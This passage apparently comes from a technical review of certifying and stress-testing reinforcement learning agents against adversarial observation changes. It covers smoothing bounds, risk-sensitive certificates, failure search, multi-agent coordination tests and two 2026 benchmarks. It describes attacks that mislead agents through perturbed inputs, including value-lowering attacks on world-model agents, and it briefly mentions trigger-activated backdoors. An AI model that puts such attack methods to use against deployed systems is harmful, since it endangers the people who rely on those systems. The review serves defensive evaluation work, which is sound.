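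Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended the method to whole episodes in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their attacker has a total budget for the episode, √(Σ‖δₜ‖²) ≤ ε, and can divide it between the steps as it likes. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it succeeds with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

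where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the noisy policy has completed 3,000 runs without a failure, so that p is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence.

| Attacker's total budget | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| σ | 1.8% |
| 2σ | 14% |
| 3σ | 46% |

The same formula gives a lower bound on the return. If a noisy cart-pole policy scores 500 in 95% of runs, then under any attack with a budget of σ it scores 500 in at least 74% of runs, so its expected return is at least 370.

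The proof is harder for a policy than for a classifier. An attack on a classifier alters one image, so the proof only has to compare two fixed bell curves. When the target is a policy, the attacker can react to what has happened so far. For example, it might save its budget until the noise has caused a bad push, then use all of it while the pole is leaning. Its changes then depend on earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow a bell curve with a fixed shift.

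Kumar and colleagues solve this in two steps. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, at least one of which does as much harm as the average. They then extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about distinguishing two distributions, to attackers who react. The resulting bound is the same as for an attacker who uses the whole budget to change one number in the first observation. Intuitively, the noise is equally strong at every step and in every direction, so the attacker can't gain by waiting. A real attacker may still do more harm later in the episode, but never enough to violate the bound.

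The guarantee holds only if the noise stays on during use, which can lower the return when nobody attacks, and if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. The attack budget also covers the whole episode, while most of the attacks in earlier comparisons had a separate budget for each step. Everett and colleagues' cart-pole attacker could change each of four inputs by 0.075 at each of 200 steps, a total of about 2.1 in Euclidean norm. With σ = 0.2, this is more than ten standard deviations, too large for the bound to be useful. Keeping the total within 2σ would require noise with a standard deviation of about one radian on the pole's angle, but the episode ends when that angle reaches 0.21 radians.

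### Certifying actions and returns

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use smoothing to certify single actions as well as returns. They average the action values over the noise and compare the two best actions. If q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of these actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no change to the observation smaller than

r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

can alter the choice. With σ = 0.2, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, r is about 0.06. CROP only runs the network on many noisy inputs, so it can handle larger networks than CARRL, but its certificate holds with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

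CROP bounds the return in two ways. Global smoothing runs many noisy episodes and derives a statistical bound from their returns. Local smoothing works out which actions an attacker could cause in each state, follows each one, and takes the lowest return at the end of any branch. The second bound is tighter, but the number of branches can grow quickly. If an attacker can cause either of two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million branches. In an environment with chance events, the search would also have to follow their possible outcomes. The researchers applied CROP to policies from several robust training methods in two Atari games, a driving task and cart-pole.

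### Certificates that account for risk

Two policies with the same average return can differ greatly in their worst runs. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a score that penalises variation:

U = (1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0

where R is the return of an episode. For small β, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance. With β = −0.6, a policy that always earns 1 scores 1, while a policy that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability scores only 0.72.

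Li and colleagues' method builds on ReCePS, a 2024 certificate for the average return. It replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search, containing every probability distribution over runs within a certain distance of the undisturbed one. The lowest score in the larger set is therefore a lower bound on the score under any real attack. Finding this bound requires choosing two numbers. Li and colleagues choose them using a small sample of runs, evaluate the bound on a larger sample and subtract a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality, so that the result holds with 99% confidence.

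The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues correctly argue that this change affects everything that follows, but an attacker could also wait until a later step, such as the tenth. Kumar and colleagues proved for their own bound that waiting does not help. Their result may well extend to Li and colleagues' bound, since both compare the same noisy distributions, but Li and colleagues assume the restriction without proving that it is harmless.

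The bounds also become loose quickly. For a limit on the sum of all changes, the distance that the larger set has to allow is

2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1

which is the most that an attack can change the probability of any event. In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. At ε = 0.2 the formula already gives 0.95, and the tests used values of ε up to 1. Over most of that range, nearly all the probability can move to the worst runs, so the certificate can promise little more than the lowest possible return. In cart-pole, where σ was 0.2, the formula gives 0.38 at ε = 0.2 and 0.79 at ε = 0.5.

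Risk-averse training generally produced higher certificates than ordinary training, especially at large budgets. This may be partly because certificates at large budgets depend mostly on the worst runs, which risk-averse training is meant to improve. Too much caution lowered the certificates, however. In Lunar Lander, they rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

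A third task, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine that wears out, suggests a reason. An early repair costs 2, and a repair after the machine has reached its worst state costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so a reading that makes the machine look slightly healthier than it is seldom leads to a breakdown. An extremely risk-averse agent keeps repairing machines that are still in good condition.

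Li and colleagues present the bounds only as curves and do not report returns under real attacks, so the gap between the certificates and measured performance is unknown. A policy with a higher certificate is not necessarily harder to attack. Training an attacker against the noisy policy would help to measure the gap. If the certificate guarantees a return of 370 and the strongest attacker found reduces the return to 450, the worst-case return lies between 370 and 450.

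### Searching for likely failures and near misses

Random testing spends most of its runs on conditions that the system handles easily. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, trains a second program to choose the disturbances. Its aim is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

max over w₁, …, w_T of Σ log p(wₜ), subject to the run ending in failure

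where p(wₜ) is the probability of disturbance wₜ under normal conditions. Suppose a drone crashes after one gust of four standard deviations, and also after four consecutive gusts of 1.5. If the gusts follow a bell curve, the second sequence is about 33 times as probable, so the search prefers it. An attacker who only minimises the return would have no reason to prefer either. This makes stress testing better suited to wind and wear, where engineers want to know which failures to expect.

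Falsification searches for any run that breaks a written requirement. The tester gives the program a range of conditions and a score for how close each run came to a violation. For cart-pole, the score could be

ρ = min over t of ( 12° − |θₜ| )

where θₜ is the pole's angle at step t. A run in which the pole leans by at most 5 degrees scores 7, one in which it reaches 11 degrees scores 1, and a negative score is a failure. The program then tries more conditions like those of the second run. A simple count of failures would give the search nothing to follow.

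Seo (2022), in *Verification of Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms in Autonomous Systems*, used VerifAI, a software toolkit for tests of this kind, to test a learned controller with a moving-target defence. Seo varied the strength of the attack and the properties of the environment in cart-pole and in a flight simulator, where the controller kept a Cessna 172 at the right attitude. Seo calculated how strongly each property of the environment correlated with a penalty for poor control. Such correlations can miss important failures. If an aircraft flies badly with light and heavy loads but well with average ones, the correlation between load and penalty can be zero. The procedure, which Seo calls verification, tests only the sampled settings and cannot guarantee how the controller behaves at settings between them.

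### Agents that expect different returns

A team of agents can fail when nothing disturbs it, because its members choose actions that do not fit together. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) introduce DisQ, a way of deciding which starting states are worth testing. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return from the same state. DisQ adds up the differences between their estimates:

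D(s) = Σ over pairs i < j of | max Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qⱼ(s, a) |

Each agent's maximum is over its own actions, given its own observation. If one agent's highest estimated return is 100 and its partner's is 20, D is 80. The tester runs the team from a few random starting states to set a threshold that about one state in ten exceeds, then simulates only from states above it. Checking whether a state exceeds the threshold takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

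Gross and colleagues used DisQ to filter two kinds of test. Random testing draws starting states at random. Genetic search looks for the starting positions that give the lowest team reward, by repeatedly combining and slightly changing the two worst-scoring sets of positions found so far. A run counted as a failure if its reward fell within the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing of the same team. Even an excellent team has failures by this definition, so the results show how well each method finds a team's worst runs, not how often the team is unsafe.

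The table shows the share of simulated runs that failed. In Simple Spread, agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent tells the other where to go.

| Task and type of network | Random | Random, DisQ | Genetic | Genetic, DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
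| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Simple Spread, 4 agents, shared | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

DisQ worked best in Speaker Listener. With separate networks, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 simulated runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The average reward was 57% lower than in random testing, although the paper's text reports a maximum drop of 36.2%.

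Gross and colleagues conclude that DisQ improved both random testing and genetic search in most cases, but their failure rates support this only for random testing. DisQ raised the failure rate in 12 of 16 configurations for random testing and in eight for genetic search. With three agents and a shared network, it made genetic search much worse, perhaps because the filter rejected many of the positions that the search needed to improve.

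The filter depends on accurate value estimates. After 10 million training steps in two-agent Simple Spread, a team with a shared network failed in only 2.7% of the randomly drawn states that DisQ selected, about half the ordinary rate. After 100 million steps, the team failed in 7.7% of the selected states.

The low-reward failures are associated with poor coordination, but some may have another cause. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, the agents collided in 47.6% of failed runs and 21.7% of other runs. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in 99.2% of failed runs, but also in 64.4% of other runs.

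DisQ also misses most failures, because it checks only the starting state. Of 5,000 random runs of two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 291 failed. The agents' estimates differed by more than the threshold at the start in 22% of these failures, only later in 60%, and never in 18%. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a game where the starting positions hardly affect the outcome, the estimates never differed by that much in 63% to 85% of failures.

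### Two benchmarks from 2026

Benchmarks run a fixed set of attacks on many systems so that researchers can compare the results. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agents, attacks and defences, with 600 episodes for each. The agents were trained with DQN, PPO and SAC on Lunar Lander and a highway driving task. The attacks were a one-step gradient attack, a ten-step version of it, and an attack that changes only the most influential inputs.

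The benchmark's main score is the area under the curve of return against attack strength, divided by the area without an attack. A score of 1 means performance stayed normal on average, but an agent can score 1, or fairly high, and still do poorly at some strengths. With the strengths Mohan and colleagues used, an agent that performs normally up to half the maximum strength and gets zero return at the maximum still scores 0.75.

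| Agent and attack | No defence | Average of last 3 observations | Coarser readings | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN, one-step | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC, ten-step | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN, one-step | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC, one-step | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

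The attack had no effect on the SAC agent on the highway, but the detector reduced the agent's score to 0.15. The detector compares each observation with recent ones and replaces suspicious observations with an older one. It may have flagged ordinary changes in traffic as attacks, leaving the policy to act on outdated information.

Temporal smoothing, which averages recent observations, helped the SAC agent in Lunar Lander but nearly halved the score of the SAC agent on the highway. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that it performed consistently well. None of the attacks was adaptive, so even the good results may overstate the protection.

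Some high scores have little to do with robustness. The PPO agent in Lunar Lander scored up to 1.47 under attack without a defence, because it had learned the task so poorly that small perturbations sometimes helped. In the highway task, the PPO agent scored 1.000 under every attack and with every defence. It may take the same actions whatever it observes, in which case attacks on its observations could not harm it.

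*ARB4WM* tests agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop. These agents keep an internal estimate of their situation and update it with each image. The benchmark covers four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks, ten with a robot arm handling objects and ten in control and locomotion. Five attacks with full access to the network alter the images. They change the agent's choice of action, make that choice more random, lower the estimated value of the situation, shift the internal estimate, or make it conflict with the agent's prediction.

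Across the 80 pairs of agent and task, the most harmful attack was lowering the estimated value in 32 cases, making actions more random in 28, and directly changing the choice of action in 12. The value attack succeeds even though a Dreamer agent does not use its value estimates to choose actions after training. It presumably works by finding images that make a good situation look like a bad one, which also misleads the part of the network that chooses the action. Testing only attacks on the choice of action would have underestimated the danger for most pairs.

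The benchmark's score is again an area under a curve, but on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so an agent that performs worse without an attack also tends to score lower under attack. On four control tasks, the attack that makes the internal estimate conflict with the prediction gave an average score of 0.55 when it altered every image, 0.73 when it altered only the first half of the episode, 0.80 when it altered only the second half, and 0.94 when it altered every fourth image.

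*ARB4WM* attributes the greater harm from early attacks to errors that stay in the agent's memory. This is plausible, but an early attack can also leave the robot in a bad physical position, which would harm an agent without memory too. Correcting the agent's internal estimate when the attack stops would show how much of the harm comes from errors in memory.

Simple image defences recovered some of the lost performance. JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, helped most when the attacker ignored them and much less when it adapted to them. Recovery was lowest when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, probably because these defences also blur the thin pole.

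### When a search finds nothing

A search can prove that a system fails by finding one failure, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none. Suppose one starting state in a million leads to a crash, and there are no warning signs in nearby states. The search then has nothing to guide it and does no better than random testing, so 25,000 runs would have only about a 2.5% chance of finding the crash. A backdoor that activates only on an exact trigger is a failure of this kind.

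A search can also cover the wrong states or attacks. Testing only the states that DisQ selects would miss most of the failures in two-agent Simple Spread. The attacks in *RoAd-RL* hardly affected the highway agents, but a learned attacker or a hostile driver might. In Go, newly trained adversaries later beat defences that had stopped every known attack.

The 3/n rule also doesn't apply to a directed search, because each run depends on earlier results and the runs don't follow the distribution of conditions in normal use. If 3,000 directed runs find no failure, engineers may reasonably feel more confident, but they can't derive a failure rate from those runs.

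Importance sampling is one way to combine the two approaches. Testers make dangerous conditions more common by a known factor and correct for it afterwards. If strong gusts occur ten times as often in the tests as in reality, each crash in a strong gust counts as one-tenth of a crash. This method can estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer runs than plain sampling, provided the tests still include every condition that can cause a failure. If the testers leave one out, the estimate will be too low, and they won't be able to tell from the results.
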